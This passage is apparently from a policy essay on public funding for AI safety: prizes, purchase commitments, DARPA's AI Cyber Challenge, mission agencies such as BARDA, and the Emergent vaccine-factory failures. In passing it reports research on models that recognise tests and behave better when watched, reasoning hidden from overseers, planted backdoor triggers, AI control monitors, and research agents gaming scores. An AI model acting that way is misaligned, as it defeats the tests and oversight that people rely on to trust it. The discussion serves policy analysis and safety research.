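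Kremer and colleagues' best available comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if its coverage had risen only as fast as rotavirus coverage. The five-year difference is in the speed of distribution, not invention, and a comparison with one other vaccine can't rule out other reasons for it. An outside assessment, *Unjournal Evals*, recommended testing how robust the estimates are.

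The program could have been a bargain even if it caused only a tenth of the benefit. It would then have saved 70,000 lives for at most $1.5 billion in subsidies, or about $21,000 per life, not counting the ordinary price of the vaccine.

Some activists objected that $3.50 was more than the doses cost to make. The donors may have been able to pay less, since both companies kept supplying doses at $2.90, but the donors didn't know that in advance. By Kremer and his co-authors' figures, offering $2 would have been a bad gamble if there was even a few percent chance that the companies would refuse. A sponsor of AI safety tools would have a similar reason to risk offering too much if it thought a tool was worth far more than it cost.

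The precedent is weakest as evidence that a commitment can produce an invention, because the donors could name the strains the vaccine had to cover and mainly had to persuade companies to build enough capacity. Hardware that engineers have already prototyped would be a comparable target. But a sponsor seeking a method for reading a model's intentions couldn't estimate K or q, and might have to describe the product years before anyone understood it.

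The product might also stop being useful. Kremer and his co-authors give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic engineers have wiped out the mosquitoes. Similarly, an AI safety sponsor might promise to buy a monitor that reads agents' written reasoning, and developers might then switch to agents that don't write their reasoning down. The vaccine program's copayment, which the pilot set at $0.20 a dose, was a partial safeguard. If countries had been unwilling to pay that, the donors would have owed nothing. Requiring AI companies to pay a tenth of a monitor's price would provide a similar check.

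### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is probably the best test so far of a public prize for defensive AI. Teams had to build software to find and repair security flaws in open-source programs without human help. DARPA offered $29.5 million in total prize money and required finalists to release their systems for anyone to use (DARPA, 2024).

Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. The most detailed study of the competition is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, and others at a company that helped run the competition, so they had unusually good data but also a stake in how the contest looks. The systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on real software. The organizers had hidden 63 flaws in it, most of which they wrote themselves so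 that the AI models couldn't have memorized the answers. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models.

The scoring rules favored what a software maintainer would want. A repair earned up to six points, while an input that proved a flaw existed earned up to two. Both lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline. Teams could also earn points for linking a flaw to its repair, and lost points for incorrect links. A team that submitted too many wrong answers lost part of its score. Theori lost 16.3 points this way, which dropped it from second place to third and reduced its prize by $1.5 million.

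Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier they had found 37 percent and repaired 25 percent, though the challenges were different and the AI models had since improved. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, and Zhang and his co-authors later counted 25, of which the systems repaired 12.

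DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams spent a combined $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, or about $152 per successful task. That is cheap for security work, but it excludes two years of engineering and the prizes, which totaled about 80 times the $359,000.

The ranking measured reliability more than new ideas. According to Zhang and colleagues, about half of the flaws could have been found with a single basic technique, and a system that applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Team Atlanta won by 392.8 points to 219.4 partly because its system kept running while the second- and third-placed systems stopped partway through. Reliability is valuable in a security tool, but a sponsor that wanted a scientific breakthrough could have ended up paying for good system administration instead. The teams did, however, find 22 hidden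 flaws that standard automated testing missed.

More than half a year after the final, the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams", according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The teams had built them for a cloud environment that the organizers then shut down, and the winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. The rules required teams to publish their code, which they did, but didn't require the code to run outside that environment.

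Chin's group, also mostly at Georgia Tech, built a common framework that runs on an ordinary local machine. The group moved the winning system onto the framework and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight open-source projects. In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, took over hosting the framework (Diecks 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) reports that the teams' systems have also found bugs in the Linux kernel. DARPA had added $1.4 million in prizes, about 5 percent of the main prize money, for putting the technology into real infrastructure software. A larger share might have shortened the delay.

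### Proposals for AI safety

The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (S. 3336) would require the Department of Homeland Security to start at least one AI safety prize competition in interpretability and one in adversarial robustness, a model's ability to resist attacks meant to make it produce harmful or wrong outputs. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate in December 2025.

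The bill leaves the criteria for winning to the secretary of homeland security, who would write them after consulting the Commerce Department, NIST, NSF, the national cyber director and industry experts. The secretary could hire another organization to run the contests. For interpretability, the secretary would have to consider three things on which judges could reasonably disagree: how broadly an entry's principles apply, how useful it is in high-risk settings, and how likely it is to lead to standards.

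The bill authorizes $10 million for fiscal 2026 to 2030, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. If the department split it into two $5 million prizes and spent nothing on running the contests, a team with a 25 percent chance of winning one should spend no more than $1.25 million on its entry. That could attract a university group but not a company's best engineers, unless they wanted the prestige. PolicySoup's page tracking the bill still listed it in committee in September 2026. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

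A broader bill, S. 3809, would have NSF run a series of "AI Grand Challenges". Congress Docket's *Prize competitions for artificial intelligence research and development* lists robustness, interpretability and safety among many possible subjects, alongside farming and space. NSF would have to publish its measures of success and how it would verify them, which is more than S. 3336 requires. But the only challenge the bill requires NSF to hold is about cancer, and each winner would receive at least $10 million, so a single winner could receive as much as S. 3336 authorizes in total.

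*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, suggests rewarding developers for reaching successive safety milestones. The EU would describe a level of safety, such as how factually accurate a model is when a user asks for accuracy, and pay a fixed reward to the first developer to reach it. All developers could then compete for the next milestone. Testers would try to make each model misbehave, and a board of experts would advise on the targets and rewards.

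The ZEW plan also includes an unusual way to set the reward. The EU would ask registered developers for the smallest reward that would make them compete, and how much they would pay for AI chips. It would then offer each developer chips at the price named by another developer that asked for a similar reward. A company that overstated the reward it needed would probably be matched with one that valued chips more highly, and so be offered chips at too high a price. This gives developers some reason to be honest, although ZEW admits that they might collude. Collusion seems a serious risk because only a handful of companies can build leading models. The brief gives no total budget and leaves open which EU body would run the program.

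In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney judges research areas by how easily someone could verify a solution. He is most hopeful about hardware that would let outsiders check how a data center uses its chips, and least hopeful about AI policy, where good ideas can be harder to recognize than to produce. He places AI control, the effort to keep a possibly hostile AI system from doing harm, between the two. A sponsor could reward anyone who uses a weak model to build a supervisor that catches a stronger model misbehaving, within a fixed computing budget.

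Delaney also argues that a philanthropist whose investments are growing quickly should prefer to pay later. If the money doubles before somebody wins, the same starting sum funds a prize twice as large. A commenter on the piece objects that a researcher who could also double the money would value the delayed prize at half as much. The delay helps only if the sponsor earns better returns than the people it wants to attract. A donor with shares in an AI company may earn better returns than a university team with a bank loan, but that team may be unable to wait for the prize.

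The Center for Global Development's essay on purchase commitments, written for donors newly rich from AI, includes designs for $10 billion to $12 billion of commitments to buy health, climate and pandemic products, but none for AI safety. The author says there have been few purchase commitments partly because of a lack of institutions able to run them, and proposes an "AMC bank" (for advance market commitments) that would hold the money, standardize contracts and verify results. Purchase commitments for AI safety would need much the same services, but someone would first have to decide what to buy.

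### Meeting the target without improving safety

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people have a reason to aim for it. The ZEW brief gives the example of a safety score that checks whether a model avoids certain words. A developer could remove those words while the model still gives the same dangerous advice in different words. The brief also notes that the safest model would produce nothing, so the target has to include usefulness. ZEW suggests measuring usefulness by having the public vote between anonymous models, but voters may prefer a confident answer to a correct one.

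The AI Cyber Challenge study shows how often this can happen even with a well-understood target. The researchers gave the competition's flaws to two AI agents, a general-purpose coding agent and one specialized in security repairs. Automatic tests checked that each repair ran, stopped the known attack and left the program's ordinary functions intact. Human reviewers then rejected 20 of the 53 repairs that passed for one agent and 26 of the 57 for the other. Some repairs had stopped an infinite loop by capping the number of repetitions, without fixing its cause. Others had blocked one way of reaching the flaw but left another open. The AI models cost $341 to run, and checking their work took two person-weeks of expert time.

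A bigger prize can raise the share of passing entries that don't work. Suppose a contest attracts 20 AI monitors, of which two work and 18 are merely tuned to the test. If the test passes both good monitors and a fifth of the bad ones, about 64 percent of the monitors that pass will be bad. If a larger prize attracts 80 more bad entries and no good ones, that share rises to about 91 percent. A second, independent test with the same pass rates would cut the original 64 percent to about 26 percent.

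Hidden tests are one source of such independence. The Challenge's organizers kept their planted flaws secret and scored each repair against all the teams' attacks, so a repair that stopped only one version of an attack could fail. A contest for AI monitors could likewise pay each team to break the others' entries. But entrants learn something about the hidden tests from every score they receive, so the organizers would need new tests for each round.

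An expert panel can notice a trick that no test was designed to catch, but experts are expensive, and entrants may learn to impress them instead of solving the problem. The panel must also be free to withhold the prize, which makes the reward less certain. If a firm thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the judges will reject a genuine solution, the $80 million prize has to rise to $100 million to offer the same expected reward.

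Staged awards let organizers correct their own mistakes. In the Challenge's semifinal, teams could submit a repair only for a flaw they had found themselves, which disadvantaged teams that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. The organizers changed the rule for the final and held three unscored practice rounds before it. A sponsor could also withhold half of the money until a tool has worked for a year on several companies' systems. That would test what the sponsor cares about, but small teams would have to wait longer for their money.

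Prizes and purchase commitments work best on a narrow target. Delaney suggests using one or the other for a device that lets a data center run existing AI models but not train new ones. To use invented numbers, the device might have to cost under $700, slow ordinary work by less than 2 percent, and survive three months of attacks by a well-equipped team. If the team failed, that wouldn't prove that nobody could defeat the device, but a successful attack would be obvious. Even so, a device could pass every test without making anyone safer if the data center's owner trained new models on other chips.

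There is no such test for whether someone has solved alignment. A model that behaves well for the judges may behave differently later, and a developer can't hand over a sample for an attacker to break open. Delaney imagines a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, awarded only if a varied panel of researchers agreed with great confidence that somebody had solved the problem. He doubts that a single large prize is the best approach, since progress will probably come in many small steps.

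A prize might also fail to attract entrants. A team that needed $100 million and had a 1 percent chance of winning would need a prize of $10 billion to break even. The teams best able to try would be in AI companies that already have strong reasons to solve the problem and access to more money than the prize. A mistaken award could also do harm, because companies and governments might rely on a solution that only looked right.

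Some narrow pieces of alignment research are easier to judge. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for working out the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. They knew the answer, just as DARPA's organizers knew where they had hidden the flaws. But a method that finds planted triggers might miss goals that a model picks up by accident in training. Delaney also warns that interpretability changes so quickly that a prize for one approach could be out of date within a year.

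### Who would buy the result?

Unlike a prize, which needs only a sponsor, a purchase commitment also needs somebody to use the product. Suppose the device for data centers costs $300 to make, and a buyer promises to take 200,000 at $700 each. A successful supplier would earn $80 million after production costs, just enough for the firm with $20 million of research costs and a 25 percent chance of success to break even on average. But if the buyer must pay only for installed devices and data centers accept only 50,000, a successful supplier would earn $20 million, and the firm's expected earnings of $5 million would not cover its research costs.

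The vaccine donors had governments that wanted the product and clinics that could deliver it. Philanthropists could pay for the devices, but they couldn't make a data center install them. No treaty requires the devices, so demand might appear suddenly if governments reached an agreement, or it might never appear. A donor could still promise to buy a small number now, much as DTRA paid for its hydrolysis machine before Syria agreed to disarm.

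AI companies are the natural buyers of monitors and security tools. Frontier, a group led by the payments company Stripe, has committed $1.8 billion to buying permanent carbon removal, and AI companies could similarly pool money to buy safety tools. They would want to write the specification for those tools, but Kremer and colleagues warn that firms lobby for requirements that suit their own products and exclude their rivals'. An independent body would therefore have to write the specification, with technical advice from the companies.

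Governments are the most plausible buyers of tools that mainly protect outsiders. But a company has little reason to trust a government's promise to buy if it depends on a new appropriation every year. Project BioShield dealt with this by setting aside ten years of purchase money in advance. An AI safety buyer could do the same on a smaller scale, starting with tools for the government's own data centers, where the government can order installation without a treaty or a company's consent.

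## Do the conditions that made these agencies work hold for AI?

BARDA, the PDCO and DTRA had advantages that an AI safety agency might lack. Five of them seem to have mattered most:

- Officials could specify the threat.
- Somebody could test a proposed defense.
- No private buyer would pay for it.
- Capable suppliers existed.
- The agency could reach whatever it had to protect or change.

The first three conditions hold for some AI safety problems but not others. The fourth is partly met, since suppliers exist but are short of people. The last holds only where AI companies cooperate. But none of the older agencies met all five conditions perfectly either.

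### Specifying the threat

Asteroids are the easiest threat to specify, since Congress could name a size and a percentage to find. A chemist can identify sarin just as precisely, although DTRA could destroy only the stocks that Syria declared. Biological threats are harder to specify, and the virus that caused COVID-19 was on no threat list. BARDA could still respond because its staff and contracts were also useful against a new virus, so an agency can work from an incomplete list.

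Some AI threats, such as the theft of model weights or an agent's attack on another company's network, are about as concrete as anthrax. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, caving in to a user's false belief, and obeying instructions hidden in a file. An official could write a requirement for any of them.

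Other failures have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues explain that some are new, while others seemed too minor to measure in weaker models but could become dangerous in a more capable successor. Smallpox changes little from year to year, but an AI agency's list of threats could be out of date within months.

### Testing a solution

NASA measured the effect of DART by timing an asteroid's orbit. BARDA often has to rely on animal studies, which are less direct. AI safety is harder to measure because a model, unlike an asteroid or a virus, may behave better when it is being tested.

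An AI model might behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a national security think tank, reports that in some evaluations Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often.

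Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of its tests and behaves well whenever it does, but attacks another system in 1 percent of the runs it takes to be real. It would have about a 13 percent chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without an attack. If it never recognized a test, that chance would be almost zero.

A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason without having any information about the test. CNAS describes an agent that learned to complete an obstacle course by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end instead of to the coin.

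A careless government buyer could make deception by AI models harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning sometimes reveals a plan to deceive. CNAS warns that if the government penalizes developers for such reasoning, they may train their models to hide it. BARDA doesn't have this problem, because rejecting a vaccine doesn't change the virus.

Tests of containment are easier to trust because they don't require knowing what a model would do on its own. An agency can test a secure data center or a monitor by hiring people to attack it or by instructing a model to misbehave. So the second condition can hold for tools that limit what AI systems can do, but it mostly fails for claims that a very capable system can run safely without those limits.

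### What companies will pay for themselves

Smallpox drugs have almost no customers outside government, but AI companies have millions of customers who want reliable products. CNAS thinks alignment may soon limit how much organizations can use AI, which would give developers a commercial reason to improve it. A public agency might then pay for work that companies were about to do anyway.

Kraprayoon expects companies to fix failures that customers notice or that could get the companies sued, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a self-driving car that crashes. He thinks they will do too little in three other areas. One is basic research on abilities that models develop unexpectedly, which is expensive and earns little in the short term. Another is protection against foreign intelligence services, which could take years of joint work. The third is harm from interactions between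 many companies' agents, because nobody knows who would be liable.

Competition also limits what companies do about problems they recognize. Their valuations depend on visibly better models, and CNAS argues that this makes it hard for managers to justify moving scarce researchers and chips to work on dangers that may be years away.

Even well-chosen public spending could replace some private spending. If an agency spends $100 million on safety and companies cut their own safety budgets by $40 million, total safety spending rises by only $60 million. If the companies then spend the savings on more capable models, the agency has indirectly helped fund the development whose risks it was meant to reduce.

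ARI credits the NIH with increasing biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. That is encouraging, but drug companies have a reason to invest more because they can sell products based on NIH research, so the example is weaker evidence for safety tools with no customers. An agency funding those tools would, however, have little private spending to displace. The risk of displacement is greatest for tools that companies partly want, such as agent monitors. For those, an agency could require each company to pay a share, as BARDA usually does, and check that the share is new spending and not a relabeled part of the company's existing budget.

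### Safety work that makes AI more useful

Safety research can also speed up AI development. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Better alignment would probably have a similar effect, because it would let organizations give AI systems more access and authority.

If a monitor halved the chance that an agent causes a serious accident, but customers responded by running three times as many agents, the number of serious accidents would rise by half. This is a reason to count total accidents as well as accidents per agent. Monitors could still be worth using, since the extra agents would also do useful work and companies might have deployed many of them without the monitor.

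An agency could reduce the problem by favoring work that does little to improve a model, such as physical security, incident response and equipment for verifying treaties. The problem would be harder to reduce for new training methods or AI agents that do research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) notes that progress in capabilities is generally easier to measure than progress in alignment. A tool that improves whatever researchers can measure may therefore help capabilities more than alignment.

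### Who would do the work?

The older agencies rarely had to create suppliers from nothing. NASA had universities and JPL, and DTRA had a team at Edgewood that had already destroyed chemical weapons. BARDA had the drug industry, though VaxGen showed that a willing supplier may be unable to deliver.

AI safety has a growing group of independent suppliers. FAR.AI, a research organization, won commitments of over $30 million in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Resolution, a newer nonprofit, reports receiving a $160 million grant (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*) and aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

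Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, the UK AI Security Institute's chief scientist, and researchers from the team that ran the institute's Alignment Project. The field keeps their expertise, but the government loses people who knew how to choose and supervise alignment research, the skill a mission agency would need most. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but won't match the company shares that leading AI developers offer.

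The American government has the same difficulty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested hiring them for temporary "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kraprayoon proposes a fellowship in which researchers would run small, fast grants for fixed terms. The fellowship, the grants and support for students would together cost about $40 million a year.

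Congress can also relax the ordinary pay and hiring rules. DARPA has special authority to hire scientists and engineers for limited terms, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. These arrangements help, but agencies still can't offer recruits shares in an AI company. Borrowing staff from AI companies would bring in the right knowledge but create a conflict of interest.

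Higher pay would be politically awkward but affordable for a large agency. Paying 50 experts an extra $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, or 2.5 percent of a $1 billion budget. CAISI could not afford this, because its whole budget is less than $25 million.

Besides money, researchers thinking of leaving an AI company for a government agency would have to consider the risk of being removed because of their former employer. CAISI has recruited Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. But the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

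### How quickly could the field use more money?

The field has absorbed more money than skeptics might have expected. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024. It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The 2026 figure is close to BARDA's annual budget, although the two aren't strictly comparable because some of the grants cover several years.

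Funding commitments don't prove that the field can spend the money well. Coefficient Giving calls the amounts a proxy and says that promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them. A new public agency would compete for the same people. If 1,000 people can do the work and a budget doubles before anyone trains more, the extra money may mostly raise salaries.

Resolution's grant shows one way to deal with this. It has a base of $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well the organization hires and how much computing power it needs. A public agency could release money to suppliers in the same way if Congress gave it funds that didn't expire at the end of the fiscal year. The agency would then have less reason to rush weak projects through in September.

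### Getting access to the models

Nobody can refuse NASA permission to hit an asteroid, but DTRA could secure Russian weapons only while Russia agreed. An AI safety agency would be closer to DTRA's position, because AI companies own the most advanced models and much of the computing power, and employ many of the experts. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that leading AI developers are uniquely placed to do alignment research that depends on such models and large amounts of computing. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders would find it hard to dispute.

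Voluntary access can still be productive. Transformer found that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, but none from CAISI. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and close to six times its funding. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the budget ratio at about eight to one. It also notes that companies can limit the access of the independent firms they hire or stop using them.

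Access doesn't guarantee influence either. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the Commerce Department restricted it in 2026. According to Transformer, presidential advisers and business leaders fought over the decision, and the test results apparently had little effect.

Public computing could reduce the dependence on companies. Much of the research by Chen and colleagues used small open models, and each method took about half an hour of training on one AI chip. The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up science with AI, is a partial precedent for larger experiments. Companies have promised it $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But faster science creates customers for AI, and companies may be less generous toward research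 that could delay a product.

A government that buys a lot of AI could also make access for safety researchers a condition of its contracts. That wouldn't bind a company that can do without government business, and it wouldn't apply to foreign developers.

### When AI agents do the research

AI agents could ease the shortage of researchers by doing more of the work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) tested agents on training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI smarter than themselves.

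Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two people spent seven days adapting known methods and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97 percent in five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on math problems and, less well, on coding, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a commercial model.

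Chen and colleagues later set newer agents to work on their ten alignment failures. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models, looked at the scores and tried again. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for the experiments, while the people earned $150 an hour.

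These results make a shortage of researchers a weaker objection to public funding, at least for problems with a reliable score. At $18,000 each, $100 million would pay for about 5,500 projects like the first one. An agency could spend money on computing quickly, but it would get trustworthy results only as fast as people could verify them. If an expert needed two weeks to check each project, checking them all would take about 220 people a year.

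The agents do need checking. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They warn that an agent that did more to avoid detection could do more damage.

Bowkis and colleagues, who worked at UK AISI, argue that honest errors by AI agents doing alignment research could also be catastrophic. Much alignment research has no clear score, so people have to judge whether it is convincing. If developers train agents to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. The agents may also share the same blind spots. Ten independent studies, each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, would all be wrong about once in ten billion cases. If all ten depend on one assumption with a 5 percent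 chance of being false, they could all be wrong about once in 20.

A mission agency might therefore do more good by paying for verification than by hiring many researchers. It could run hidden tests, hire separate teams to look for flaws in the results, and pay to repeat important experiments on different models. It would still need the companies' help. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version. No outside agency could repeat that experiment without access to the unfinished model.

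### Rules, liability and levies

Regulation could create the missing buyers. If the law required every company that runs agents on a power grid to use monitors that meet a certain standard, suppliers would have customers and the agency might need to fund only their development. A weaker rule would create less demand. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make leading developers hire licensed auditors but wouldn't force them to follow the auditors' advice, according to Transformer.

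Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm and lets them choose how. It works badly for the largest disasters, because a company worth $500 billion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage. It also works badly when nobody can show whose AI agent caused the harm. Insurance requirements could help with moderate losses, but someone would still have to invent the safeguards that insurers wanted.

A levy on developers would raise money for those safeguards from the firms that create the risk. The FDA charges drug companies fees that help pay for reviewing their products. If AI developers earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million, ten times CAISI's $10 million appropriation for fiscal 2026. If the law let the agency spend that money directly, its funding would depend less on annual appropriations. But the companies might then expect a say in how the agency spent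 it. A fixed levy would also do little to discourage any particular dangerous project.

With these measures in place, an agency would still be needed where the defense doesn't exist yet. The measures could make the agency cheaper and more effective, since companies facing a rule or a lawsuit would have a reason to install the defenses it developed.

### Which conditions hold?

| Condition | Biodefense | Asteroids | Weapons reduction | AI |
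|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threat can be specified | In part, because new diseases appear | Holds | Holds for declared weapons | In part: holds for theft and known failures, fails for unknown ones |
| A solution can be tested | Mostly holds, sometimes only in animals | In part, after one deflection test | Holds for destroying weapons | In part: holds for containment, mostly fails for alignment of very capable systems |
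| No private buyer exists | Holds for most listed threats | Holds | Holds | In part: holds for protecting outsiders, fails for ordinary reliability |
| Capable suppliers exist | Holds, though some fail | Holds | Holds | Holds, but skilled people are scarce |
| The agency can reach the systems that matter | Mostly holds | Holds with enough warning | Only with consent | Fails without companies' consent |

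The case for an agency is strongest where the government is the user, because it then matters much less if a company refuses to cooperate. Congress could require companies to provide access to their most advanced models, but researchers don't yet know how to write a test for whether those models are aligned, and no law or budget can supply one.

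## How do mission agencies fail?

A mission agency can have money, legal powers and expert staff and still fail. BARDA's parent office spent some of BARDA's money on its own expenses. The government hired a vaccine factory whose faults BARDA had already documented. In 2025, a new health secretary canceled much of BARDA's work on one of the technologies behind the COVID-19 vaccines. DTRA took over the military's campaign against roadside bombs and had to pass it to the Army four years later. An AI safety agency could run into any of these problems, and some of the conditions for them already exist.

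### Emergent's factory in Baltimore

Emergent BioSolutions makes BioThrax, for many years the only anthrax vaccine licensed in the United States. The government tried to create a rival by hiring VaxGen, but that contract collapsed in 2006, leaving Emergent as the only supplier of a licensed vaccine.

In spring 2020 the government also needed factories for COVID-19 vaccines, and Emergent had one in Baltimore called Bayview. The fullest account of what happened there is *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Staff wrote it for two Democratic committee chairs, and it blames the Trump administration more than the Biden administration, but it relies heavily on internal emails and audits.

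On April 1, 2020, BARDA found "substantial evidence" that Emergent's Bayview plant wasn't following good manufacturing practice, the FDA's minimum standards for making medicines. FDA inspectors reported the same month that the plant hadn't trained employees for their jobs and had inadequate barriers against contamination and mix-ups. On May 24 the government gave Emergent a $628 million contract anyway. It also recommended the company to AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson. A BARDA audit in June and July listed three "critical" problems, including poor control of microbes, and on July 23 the government added $30 million to the contract.

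Emergent's managers knew about the problems too. In June the executive in charge of manufacturing told a colleague that "room to improve" was a huge understatement for the company's quality systems, and that he had been warning senior executives for a few years. In July he assured AstraZeneca he was confident in those systems. That month Emergent signed agreements worth $656 million with the two vaccine companies.

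Microbes ruined seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine at Emergent's plant in October and November 2020. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed the yellow tags that marked two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine as having a possible quality problem. They put the tags back that evening. In March, Johnson & Johnson discovered a batch of its vaccine that Emergent had contaminated with AstraZeneca's, and Emergent took three weeks to tell the government.

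By May 2022 the committees counted nearly 400 million lost doses. *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, added another 135 million in August, for a total of 525 million. Good Morning America explains that these figures measure doses' worth of the vaccines' key ingredient, not filled vials. About 60 million doses' worth expired while the FDA was deciding whether they were safe. The FDA released a little over 180 million doses' worth, roughly a quarter of what the plant had made or started to make.

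Emergent's chief executive apologized at a congressional hearing in May 2021. A year later, KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds* quoted a company spokesman as saying that Emergent had taken part in the investigation "willingly" and had been "forthcoming with the FDA".

### Capture or dependence?

An agency is captured when it comes to serve the firms it pays or oversees instead of the public. A dependent agency may still want what is best for the public, but it can't punish or drop a firm without hurting the public as well. Both kinds of agency may keep paying a contractor that performs badly, so the payments alone don't show whether an agency is captured or dependent.

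The documents show that the government knew about Bayview's faults and hired Emergent anyway. A captured agency would do that, but so might an honest one that needed a factory within weeks and had few to choose from. Stronger evidence of capture would be, for example, an official who rejected a better factory to help Emergent. The House staff's main findings don't include a claim that Emergent won its contract through lobbying or friends in government. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's vaccine center, said "Shame on us" when he told House Select Subcommittee staff that the FDA had simply assumed an experienced manufacturer would cope.

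The case that the government depended on Emergent is stronger. Barring the company from all federal work would have put the government's anthrax vaccine supply at risk. The government was cautious even in ending Emergent's COVID-19 contract, which it did in November 2021 after paying $330 million. BARDA's director explained that the health department could have declared Emergent in default, but preferred an agreed termination to a long and costly legal battle. The department didn't ask for its money back, because the FDA had cleared some of the vaccine.

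The form of the contract made this worse. VaxGen would have been paid only for doses it delivered, but Emergent received monthly payments for keeping its factory ready. Those payments kept the capacity available in an emergency, but they also left taxpayers with most of the loss when the capacity turned out to be poor.

Making two of Operation Warp Speed's vaccines in the same building also reduced the protection from funding several, since a worker who didn't clean up properly after handling one could spoil the other.

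### The "Bank of BARDA"

In January 2021, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2021), which handles federal whistleblower complaints, reported to the president that the health department's inspector general had confirmed part of an anonymous complaint against ASPR, BARDA's parent office. ASPR had charged BARDA's development fund for office furniture removal, news subscriptions, legal services, and the salaries of people who didn't work for BARDA. Axios' *OIG* (2021) puts those salaries at $897,491 for fiscal 2013 to 2017. BARDA officials objected for about a decade, under two administrations, and staff called the fund the "Bank of BARDA".

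In fiscal 2019 alone, ASPR improperly took about $25 million to $26 million, or under 5 percent of BARDA's development money. The investigators also found that ASPR hadn't properly reported to Congress $517.8 million in administrative spending from fiscal 2007 to 2016. ASPR couldn't show that it had spent this money on BARDA's purposes, but the investigators didn't prove that it had spent all of it on something else.

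This could go on for so long because Congress sets the amount of BARDA's funding, but the money passes through ASPR's finance office. A follow-up audit, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2018 and 2019 Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority Appropriations* (2024), found that ASPR had charged each office for shared services according to the size of its budget rather than how much it used them.

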